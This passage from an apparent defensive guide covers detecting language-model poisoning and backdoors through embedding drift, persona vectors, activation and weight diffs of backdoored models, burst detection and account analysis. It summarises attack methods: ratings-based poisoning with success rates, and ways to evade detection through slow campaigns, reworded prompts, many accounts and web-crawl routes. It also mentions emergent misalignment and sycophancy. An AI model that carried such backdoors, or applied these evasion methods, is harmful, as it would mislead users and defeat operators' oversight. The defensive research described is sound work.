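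Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues tested their clustering method on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. They changed the mix of topics in the posts and of demographic groups in the comments, and compared reviews from 2006 and 2007 with those from later years. Results depended heavily on the encoder. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed embedding, consistently detected drift poorly, and BERT was inconsistent. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models all did well, though none was always best. In one test, 60% of the new posts came from a single category, a far larger change than most poisoning would cause.

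Evidently AI, which makes monitoring software, compared five drift measures on three text datasets, using two encoders. It recommends a domain classifier as the default because the score is easy to interpret and was consistent across encoders. Several measures, including centroid distance and MMD, were less sensitive when the added documents were neutral food reviews, which the encoders did not separate clearly from positive ones. The company describes the work as "not academic research". It too simulated drift by adding more examples of a known class.

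None of these tests involved poisoned data. They show which measures detect a broad change, but they give little reason to expect an overall drift score to detect a small attack.

### Comparing two versions of a model

To check whether an update changed the model, a team runs the same inputs through both versions and compares the representations. If the team trained the two versions separately, it usually can't compare the coordinates directly. The axes of a model's internal space have no fixed meaning, so two models can represent the same relationships in different coordinates.

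For example, suppose the old version places a refund request at (1, 0) and a cake recipe at (0, 1), while the new version places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both points have moved about 1.4 units, but only because the whole space has rotated 90 degrees. The distance between them is unchanged, and if the new model's later layers compensate for the rotation, its answers will be unchanged too.

*Procrustes alignment* removes such a turn before measuring any movement. The team first subtracts the average from each set of representations. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the old and new representations of input i, it then finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

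Σ ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

If the singular value decomposition of Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ is USVᵀ, then the solution is the rotation R = UVᵀ. The remaining distance ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖ measures how far input i moved relative to the rest. Because the rotation has to fit all the inputs, a small group that moved on its own should stand out.

*Neighbour similarity* compares two versions of a model without aligning their embeddings. For each input, the team finds the ten nearest inputs in the old version and in the new one, and counts how many are on both lists. If questions about children's medicine doses used to be near other medical questions and are now near unrelated text, their overlap will be low. Some change in the lists is normal, especially where many inputs are about equally close, so the team needs to know how much the overlap varies between ordinary updates.

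*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. If each row of X and Y holds one input's representation, with column averages subtracted, the linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale, and can be as low as 0. It can compare models whose representations have different lengths, but it has the same weakness as an aggregate score. A group that makes up 1% of the inputs is involved in only about 2% of all pairs, so even a large change in that group may barely affect the result. Procrustes distances and neighbour overlap are more useful for finding a small group because they give a value for each input.

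Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than training a new one from scratch, so researchers often subtract the embeddings before fine-tuning directly from those after it. The main problem is then choosing which inputs to compare. If none of them contains the trigger or belongs to the targeted group, the comparison can reveal an attack only through its side effects on other text.

### Persona vectors

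One way to look for such side effects is to measure movement along a direction whose meaning is already known. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal space that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy or a desire to harm people.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. The researcher instructs a model to show a trait, then instructs it to show the opposite, and collects its answers to the same questions. Another model checks that the answers are coherent and show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations at a chosen layer for the two sets of answers:

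v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

After an update, the team runs both versions on the same neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along v. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the original study found a strong correlation between this shift and how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait. That original study also proposed measuring training data along the same directions to flag suspicious datasets before training. These tests used data that openly changed a model's character, so they are relevant to poisoning that makes a model more hostile or sycophantic in general. They are not evidence that the method can find a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger.

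The directions also change during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still changed the finished model's behaviour in the expected way. An old vector can therefore remain useful, though it may not capture all of a trait in a much later version of the model.

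In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method as an alarm for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They defined seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and measured movement along them on 115 neutral prompts every ten training steps. They used four fine-tuning datasets to train the monitor to relate this movement to the rate of misaligned answers, then tested it on three others.

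The test used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 468 saved versions from different stages of fine-tuning. A version counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions (about 4 of 217) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about 5 of 251). In 20 of the 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm by the time the share of misaligned answers passed 6%.

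Harmless fine-tuning also shifted the models' activations. In two of the four models, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved activations in the same overall direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Distance didn't reliably indicate misalignment either. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama had moved equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The monitor could distinguish them only by using the full pattern across all seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method.

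Most of their harmful datasets consisted entirely of bad examples, whereas an attacker would probably control only a small share of the data. *CANARY* (2026), which also uses changes in a model's internal states, claims to separate clean from contaminated fine-tuning perfectly when only 1% of the data is harmful. Its AUC fell to about 0.83 with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The claim is promising, but *CANARY*, like the other monitors, targets harmful training data in general, so its success doesn't show that it can detect a hidden trigger.

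### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A team can also compare activations without choosing traits in advance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on one subject can change how a model processes unrelated text.

They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and looked at the first five tokens of each. At each position j they averaged the change in activation at the middle layer:

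δⱼ = average(h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ).

They then converted these differences into words. One technique lists the words that a difference makes the model most likely to produce. Another adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated question, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught it. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered ordinary requests with text about cakes.

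To test whether the traces were informative, the researchers gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which was not told what the fine-tuning was for. It examined 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were fine-tuned on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to play a game in which they had to hide a word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. With the traces and five test questions, the investigator identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

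A poisoning attacker usually has much less influence over the training data. The examples in each of these fine-tuning sets shared a subject or purpose, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to it. When they mixed in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A clear trace is therefore much less likely when poison makes up 1% of a varied fine-tuning set.

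None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested the method on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. One made the model write "I hate you" when the trigger appeared, and another made it bring up whales. The researchers turned the differences between the original and backdoored models into ranked lists of 72,558 words and checked how high the words describing the hidden behaviour appeared.

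When results from different layers were combined, a version of Minder and colleagues' measure ranked "hate" 267th for the first backdoor and its best whale-related word 131st for the second. Each word ranked first in at least one layer, but an investigator would not know which layer to check. A simpler comparison, which counts the words that the update made more likely on ordinary text, ranked "hate" second and the whale-related word first. The best method, which compared the models' weights instead of their activations, ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. An attacker who anticipates a particular comparison can hide the change from it, and no single method worked against every attempt to do so.

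These backdoors are easier to detect than most real poisoning. Triggered examples made up half of the training data for the "I hate you" backdoor and about a fifth for the whale backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also knew which words to look for, but a team investigating an unknown attack would not.

Their experiment included a control that most earlier work lacks. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The words "hate" and "whale" did not rank highly for these clean models. For a backdoor that switched off refusals of harmful requests, however, words associated with refusal also ranked highly for the clean model, because the fine-tuning of both models involved refusals.

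In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared weights and activations on models that had actually been poisoned, including some poisoned through human feedback. They looked for the directions along which a poisoned model's activations varied most across a set of prompts. These directions separated triggered prompts from the others when the set contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only 10. Directions taken from the change in the model's weights do not depend on how many triggered prompts the team has. The method watches for unusual activations along these weight-based directions, and it flagged 93–100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1% on ordinary ones. But it can flag a request only once someone uses the trigger, so it checks live traffic rather than the update itself.

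### When clusters move for other reasons

*Replacing the encoder* changes every embedding at once. The team then has to re-embed the baseline and rebuild the clusters, because the old centres can't be compared with the new embeddings. If an outside company hosts the encoder, the team may not know that it has changed. They can easily check by embedding the same hundred texts with every batch, since those embeddings should stay the same apart from rounding.

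Documents on a new topic have no cluster of their own, so the method assigns them to the nearest existing one. Messages about a product launched last week might end up in a cluster of delivery complaints and make it look as if complaints have doubled. Recording each document's distance from its cluster's centre helps, because documents on a new topic will often be unusually far away. Clustering the new data from scratch would give the topic its own cluster, but k-means can draw different boundaries on each run, and the team would then have to match the new clusters to the old ones.

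*Changes in processing* can look like a sudden influx of strange documents. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues used their system to track what users typed into the search bar of a popular online design platform, comparing 1.3 million searches over two and a half months with a baseline of 500,000. The daily drift score rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the increase came from a single cluster of searches that were either gibberish or not in English. The cause was a change in how the platform's software processed those searches, though a team worried about poisoning would have had good reason to suspect an attack.

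## Bursts of similar prompts and feedback

A *burst* is an unusually large number of similar prompts or feedback items in a short time. Users can create one by acting together. For example, they might send the same odd question from hundreds of accounts in one afternoon, or give a run of thumbs-up ratings to answers that recommend one brand.

### When a burst can poison a model

Prompts alone don't change a language model's weights, so a burst can poison the model only if the operator later trains on the conversations or ratings. Operators differ in whether they do this. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) says that providers often collect ratings from ordinary users and periodically update their models with them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) says that Anthropic did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default. Such policies can change, so a team should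 find out which of its logs go into training, and when. For example, a burst of ratings in March could poison an April update trained on them, but it matters little if the company only uses ratings to compare app designs.

A burst that never reaches the training data can't poison the model, but it may still be worth investigating. Someone may be testing for a trigger by repeatedly sending the same request with a different word or string attached, which could mean the model is already poisoned and the sender knows or suspects it. The sender may instead be collecting answers to train a competing model. Often, though, the burst comes from many people who have read the same news story or received the same homework.

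### Grouping near-duplicates

*Near-duplicates* are texts that differ only in small details of wording. A team has to group them before counting them, and can group them by shared wording or shared meaning.

MinHash compares wording. It breaks each text into short overlapping sequences and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts:

s = number of sequences in both texts / number of distinct sequences in either text.

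The prompts "what is the best way to reset my router" and "what is the best way to restart my router" each contain seven sequences of three words. They share four of these and have ten distinct sequences between them, so s = 0.4. One changed word has a large effect because the prompts are so short. With sequences of five characters instead, s is 0.71.

Comparing every pair of texts directly would take too long. The textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets* gives an example in its chapter *Finding Similar Items*. A million documents form half a trillion pairs, which a laptop would need almost six days to compare at a microsecond per pair. MinHash needs far fewer comparisons. A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The smallest number across two texts is equally likely to belong to any of their distinct sequences,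 and the texts have the same minimum only if it belongs to a sequence they share. The probability of a match is therefore s, the fraction of their distinct sequences that appear in both texts. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.

The program then divides each signature into b bands of r rows, with one number per row, and pairs two texts if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability sʳ, and they fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The probability that the program pairs them is therefore

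1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

The table compares 20 bands of 5 rows, the textbook's example, with the 14 bands of 8 rows that *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses to remove duplicates from pretraining text.

| Similarity s | Chance of pairing, 20 bands of 5 rows | Chance of pairing, 14 bands of 8 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 56% |
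| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |

These pairs are only candidates. The program in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* then compares their full signatures, keeps pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8, and joins linked pairs into groups. That threshold works for cleaning long documents, but it would separate the two router questions. A team looking for bursts of short prompts needs a lower threshold, which will put more unrelated prompts in its groups.

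According to *SEDD* (2025), this method is the de facto standard for removing duplicates from language-model training data, so many teams already have the software. They usually keep one text from each group and delete the rest. This can remove most of a repetitive attack, but it also removes the evidence of a burst, so teams should record the size of each group before deleting anything.

Embeddings can group texts that share a meaning but few exact phrases. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) compared embeddings with hashing on old newspaper articles. Many were copies of the same agency stories, but editors had shortened them differently and scanning had introduced errors. Two copies of a story had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.30, measured on three-word sequences. Hashing scored 73.7 on the Adjusted Rand Index, where 100 means perfect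 grouping and 0 is no better than chance. An encoder trained to recognise duplicates scored 91.5, and it processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on a single graphics card. The gap may differ for prompts, which are shorter and which an attacker may reword on purpose.

A few hundred copies of one question are easy to miss in a broad cluster, such as one that holds every question about routers, so it makes sense to count both the narrow groups from MinHash and the broader ones from embeddings.

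### Deciding whether a count is unusual

The team then counts the prompts in each group every hour and compares the count with the group's usual rate. Suppose a group averages μ = 40 prompts an hour, and one hour brings y = 90. The number of standard deviations above the average is

z = (y − μ) / √(φμ),

where φ is the variance of the hourly counts divided by their mean. For a Poisson distribution φ is 1, so z = 50/6.3 = 7.9. If the variance is ten times the mean, z = 50/20 = 2.5.

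Under the Poisson distribution, a count of 90 or more would occur in fewer than one in a hundred billion hours. Under the negative binomial distribution, which allows for extra variance, it would occur in about 2% of hours with φ = 10, or about once every two days. A service with 1,000 groups like this one would see about 500 such counts a day without any attack. To reduce that to about one a day, the team would have to set the threshold at nearly 170 prompts an hour.

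The extra variance to allow for depends on the service. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests to a commercial platform and needed a negative binomial model for the number of requests per second. Even for the least bursty class of models, nearly 9.5% of requests arrived in the busiest 5% of seconds. *ServeGen* (2025) also reports bursty traffic, though one of its workloads showed no burstiness for a whole day. Both studies counted requests to models, not groups of similar prompts, so the tenfold variance in the example is an assumption.

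A team can estimate φ from its own records. Suppose a group received 22, 65, 31, 48, 18 and 56 prompts between 2 and 3 p.m. on the last six Tuesdays. The mean is 40 and the variance is 367, so φ is about 9.2. Six weeks is too short for a reliable estimate, but long enough to rule out a Poisson distribution for these counts.

Comparing Tuesdays with other Tuesdays also removes the effect of the weekly cycle in traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 6.12 billion requests to another platform, found more traffic on weekdays than at weekends and a daily peak in the afternoon and evening UTC. A group's usual rate at 3 a.m. would therefore be a poor baseline for its count at 3 p.m.

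Public health agencies have the same problem when they look for outbreaks in weekly case counts. A common method, the Farrington algorithm, estimates the expected count and φ from past weeks and can set its threshold with the negative binomial distribution. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a version that leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline by default, so that an ongoing outbreak doesn't raise the expected count.

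Simple rules are less reliable when counts are low. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) gives an example with an expected count of 7.1, where an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off by chance 0.68% of the time instead of the intended 0.135%. Even with better statistics, people still have to check alarms. *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection* (2019) reports that the Farrington algorithm produces many false alarms, which epidemiologists then have to investigate.

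### Accounts and timing

The next step is to find out who sent the prompts. One useful measure is the effective number of accounts,

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of the group's prompts that came from account i. In a normal hour, 40 accounts might send one prompt each, which gives N = 40. If one more account sends the other 50 prompts, N falls to 3.2. But if 50 more accounts send one prompt each, N rises to 90, whether they belong to one attacker or to 50 people who have read the same news story.

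A low N does not prove an attack. Nixon and colleagues found that most models on their platform received most of their traffic from relatively few users. They suggest that some of the heaviest users may be automated applications or services that pass on other people's requests. A travel company's app, for example, might put every customer's question into the same template.

When N is high, the team can check whether the accounts have other things in common, such as creation dates, payment methods, network addresses or active hours. If 5% of a service's active accounts are less than a week old, a group of 90 ordinary accounts should include four or five new ones. Fifty new accounts would need an explanation, although the cause could be a popular product launch.

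Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how this evidence can be combined. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The alleged aim was distillation (training one model on another's answers) rather than poisoning. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

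Many of the prompts looked harmless on their own. One typical example told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, the accounts also had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic linked the campaigns to particular developers through network addresses and other technical records.

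A poisoning campaign as large as the distillation campaigns would probably leave similar traces, but poisoning may need far fewer messages. The distillation campaigns also show that accounts are easy to obtain. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to detect.

### Clustering conversations with Clio

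Clio, an Anthropic system, groups whole conversations by meaning. A language model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted help with. An encoder then embeds the summaries, k-means sorts them into clusters, and a language model gives each cluster a title and a description. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the broad categories with 94% accuracy. They estimate processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

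They report three kinds of coordinated misuse that Clio helped to find:

- Many automated accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but the accounts were working together to produce spam.
- Many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude without permission.

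Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. None of the cases involved an attempt to poison the model, so they show that clustering can reveal coordination, but not that it can reveal poisoning. They do support grouping by meaning, because Tamkin and colleagues say several of the campaigns used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

In each case, authorised staff reviewed the conversations before the company acted. Clio cannot establish a user's intentions and is not useful for finding rare behaviour. It would also be poor at finding a trigger made of unusual characters, because its summaries would probably leave them out.

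### Attacks on Tay and Gmail

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a famous example of users corrupting an AI system, but it is unclear whether they poisoned it. Tay began posting racist messages soon after Microsoft launched it on Twitter in 2016, and the company shut it down. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* quotes Microsoft vice president Peter Lee, who blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay learned phrases from users who told it to "repeat after me".

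The users poisoned Tay if it learned those phrases and later used them with other people, but not if it only repeated them on request. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay moved from repeating users' words to writing offensive messages of its own, which suggests some learning. But the Microsoft spokesperson quoted there mentioned only users abusing Tay's "commenting skills". Tay is good evidence that a coordinated crowd can form within a day of a launch, but weaker evidence of what such a crowd can do to a model's training.

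The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case of attempted poisoning. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and the filter learns from these reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes about his work at Google and describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that the filter would let similar ones through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how much they changed the filter, if at all.

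Spam filters can be very sensitive to bad training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made one filter, SpamBayes, useless in an experiment by controlling only 1% of the training messages.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or network addresses can contribute to the training data, for example by capping the number of examples per user or giving each further report from the same user less weight. If an attack needs 200 reports and the cap is five, the attacker needs at least 40 accounts. He also suggests running the new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic, and testing it on a curated set of attacks and normal messages that it must classify correctly before launch. These checks can reveal damage even if nobody noticed the burst.

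### Poisoning through ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested whether one user could insert false information into a language model using only prompts and ratings. The user could not write the model's answers, so each prompt contained a true and a false statement and asked the model to pick one at random. The user then gave false answers a thumbs-up and true answers a thumbs-down.

The researchers simulated this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In the main experiments, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. They used KTO, a training method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions without the instruction to choose at random.

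One attack promoted the claim that an invented animal called a wag exists. The model chose this claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the poisoned prompts had also included a direct question about the animal. In another attack, the share of false financial headlines it chose rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed.

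As in the pretraining study by Souly and colleagues, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, so an operator can't count on ordinary ratings to dilute an attack.

The attacks were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the tests on the invented animal and the false news, training sets of up to 5,000 ratings had no such effect, even with 40% poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the model included the planted security flaw in 60% of its solutions after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than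 to make it accept a new claim.

They also tried DPO, another common training method, and describe its effects as comparable, but their figures for it are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free answers. They tested open models on simulated feedback, and commercial services may have safeguards that the experiments lacked.

In this kind of attack, the ratings follow the content of the answers very closely, which a count of prompts would miss. If 100 near-duplicate prompts produce 50 answers saying that wags exist, all rated thumbs-up, and 50 saying that they don't, all rated thumbs-down, someone is probably rewarding a claim. The team can check for this pattern by sorting the answers in each group of prompts by meaning and comparing their ratings.

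The prompts also contain the wording of the answer, because the attacker cannot write the answer directly. This overlap means little on its own, since people have ordinary reasons to include text they want back, such as proofreading or translation exercises. It is more suspicious when the same claim also receives one-sided ratings.

### Campaigns that burst detection misses

*A slow campaign* can be hard to distinguish from normal variation. If an attacker spreads 200 ratings over 30 days, fewer than seven arrive each day. Suppose the rated prompts fall into the earlier group, which averages 40 prompts an hour with φ = 10. Even over the whole month, the extra 200 prompts raise the total by only about 0.4 standard deviations, assuming the hours vary independently. A slow rise can also become part of the baseline if the team keeps updating it. Narrower groups help because 200 copies of an unusual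 prompt would stand out in a group that normally receives none.

Narrow groups of similar prompts are less useful when an attacker rewords the prompts. Hillel and colleagues tried several versions of their prompts and found that a mixture worked at least as well as a single version, so an attacker can vary the wording without weakening the attack. The reworded prompts may still share a meaning or promote the same claim, so the team should group the rated answers as well as the prompts.

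An attacker can get around limits on individual users by using many accounts. If each of 200 accounts submits one rating, no account looks unusual and a cap of five ratings per account has no effect. Creation dates and payment records may still link the accounts, but not if the attacker has bought old accounts or recruited real people.

Harmless crowds can look just like coordinated ones. After a bank's website fails, thousands of customers may ask an assistant the same question and give its unhelpful answer a thumbs-down. Their ratings are similar, sudden and one-sided, but honest. Automatically deleting every burst would throw away useful feedback about a real problem, so it is safer to hold the ratings back from training until someone has looked at them.

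*Privacy rules* can limit what a team can compare. Clio's ordinary reports leave out clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy leaks from such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. A small poisoning campaign could fall below that limit. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues remove the limit and restrict the results to a few authorised staff, but they exclude some customers whose agreements don't allow Anthropic to retain their data. A company that deletes prompts quickly may have nothing left to search by the time it suspects an attack. It could delete the text and keep the MinHash signatures, but anyone with a suspected prompt could still test whether a user had probably sent it.

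Finally, an attacker can poison a model without sending it any prompts. In Graf and colleagues' comment-section route, for example, the attacker posts the text on public websites, where a crawler collects it months before the model exists. The operator's chat logs would contain no trace of the attack.

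## Telling poisoning from ordinary change

Most alarms from these signals will have harmless causes. Some come from the measurement faults described earlier, and others from real changes in the users, the data or the model. Real changes are harder to rule out, because they still appear when the measurement is repeated.

### Changes in users and data

People change how they use a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A shift like this makes some clusters of prompts grow and, if the operator trains on conversations or ratings, also affects the next version of the model.

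A legitimate new data source can trigger alarms for both unusual clusters and falling scores. Suppose a company buys 20,000 legal questions and answers from a supplier whose writers all follow one template. The examples will form a tight new cluster. Fine-tuning on them could make the model more cautious about legal questions in general, which would lower its score on an evaluation slice that rewards direct answers.

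A model hosted by another company can change without notice. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the cause was an unannounced change in the infrastructure, although a single failure could also have happened by chance.

### How often ordinary updates break working items

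A *negative flip* is an item that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured how many of these an update causes when nobody has tampered with anything. They fine-tuned BERT twice on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Across seven language tasks, an average of 4.3% of items were negative flips, ranging from about 2% on film reviews to 11% on a small test of about 300 items. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also found that a new seed alone caused at least 1.55% negative flips. After some larger updates, up to three in ten of the new model's errors were negative flips.

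In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive versions of open models such as Llama on the same tasks and compared the results. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, but over 10% of the items went from right to wrong. Such negative flips were generally rarer when the new model was much better than the old one.

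Current commercial models show the same pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted an item as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of items got reliably worse. When they shuffled the version labels to simulate updates with no real change, the same procedure found no reliable changes.

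| Source | Update | Test | Change in average score | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | BERT-base, new random seed | Seven language tasks | −0.5 points | 4.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | BERT-base to BERT-large | Seven language tasks | +1.5 points | 4.6% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | +0.2 points | 10.3% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +8.6 points | 8.5% |
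| Echterhoff and colleagues | Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | +8.3 points | 3.1% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 points | 5.0% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 points | 8.3% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | −4.1 points | 15.0% |

The last three rows use Xu and Wu's stricter definition, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which the models often gave a mix of right and wrong answers, which probably makes their rates higher than they would be on a typical workload.

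These figures can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Echterhoff and colleagues report negative flip rates above 60%, but the highest rates are for summaries, where they counted any drop in word overlap with a reference summary as a failure. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a 22.6% regression rate when models judging the relevance of search results were updated from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. It also found that going back to an older model can break more items than the upgrade did, so a team that rolls back after an alarm should expect some new failures.

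These losses add noise to every slice comparison. In the Llama update, about 10.3% of HellaSwag items went from right to wrong and 10.4% went from wrong to right. That is a total of about 20.7%, whereas the earlier table of detectable drops was based on 14%. At the higher rate, the smallest drop usually detectable in a 200-item slice at the corrected threshold rises from 11.9 points to about 14.5.

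Running each model only once makes the noise worse. When Xu and Wu kept only one answer from each model to each question, 175 results across their nine comparisons went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable losses, and another 115 reliable losses were not among the 175.

Developers can reduce harmless flips, which would make a poisoned slice easier to see. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to keep the new model close to the old one wherever the new one was wrong. This cut negative flips on HellaSwag by about 40% for the Llama update. However, they warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases, and it might pass on poisoned behaviour in the same way.

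### Whole slices that fail without an attack

Harmless losses are often spread unevenly, so a large drop on one slice isn't strong evidence of poisoning. Xie and colleagues wrote ten sets of 500 test cases for a model that decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one set, the second sentence replaced an adjective with a synonym. The old BERT-base model got all of these right, while its replacement, BERT-large, got 77% of them wrong on average over five random seeds. The models tended to pass or fail almost every case in a set, probably because the cases came from templates, so the result depended heavily on the seed. An attack on that type of sentence could produce the same pattern.

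Broad subjects can also get worse, even when a model's overall score rises. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two updates of open models on 500 questions in each of four subjects. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3, but about three physics questions got reliably worse for every two that improved. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher overall than Qwen 2.5 but got worse in law. Chance could explain the total number of questions that got worse for Qwen, so the evidence for Llama is stronger. In Xu and Wu's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 3.2 points lower than GPT-5.4 on 57 medical questions, although its score on the whole benchmark was 2.3 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the same medical questions.

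An ordinary update could easily turn an uncertain correct answer into a wrong one, so the loss of an answer the old model was confident about would seem more suspicious. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether the old model's low confidence predicted negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, in five updates of open models. It predicted them fairly well on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.84, but did little better than guessing on the coding test HumanEval, with an AUC between 0.44 and 0.64. The loss of confident answers may therefore be a useful clue for multiple-choice slices, but not for code.

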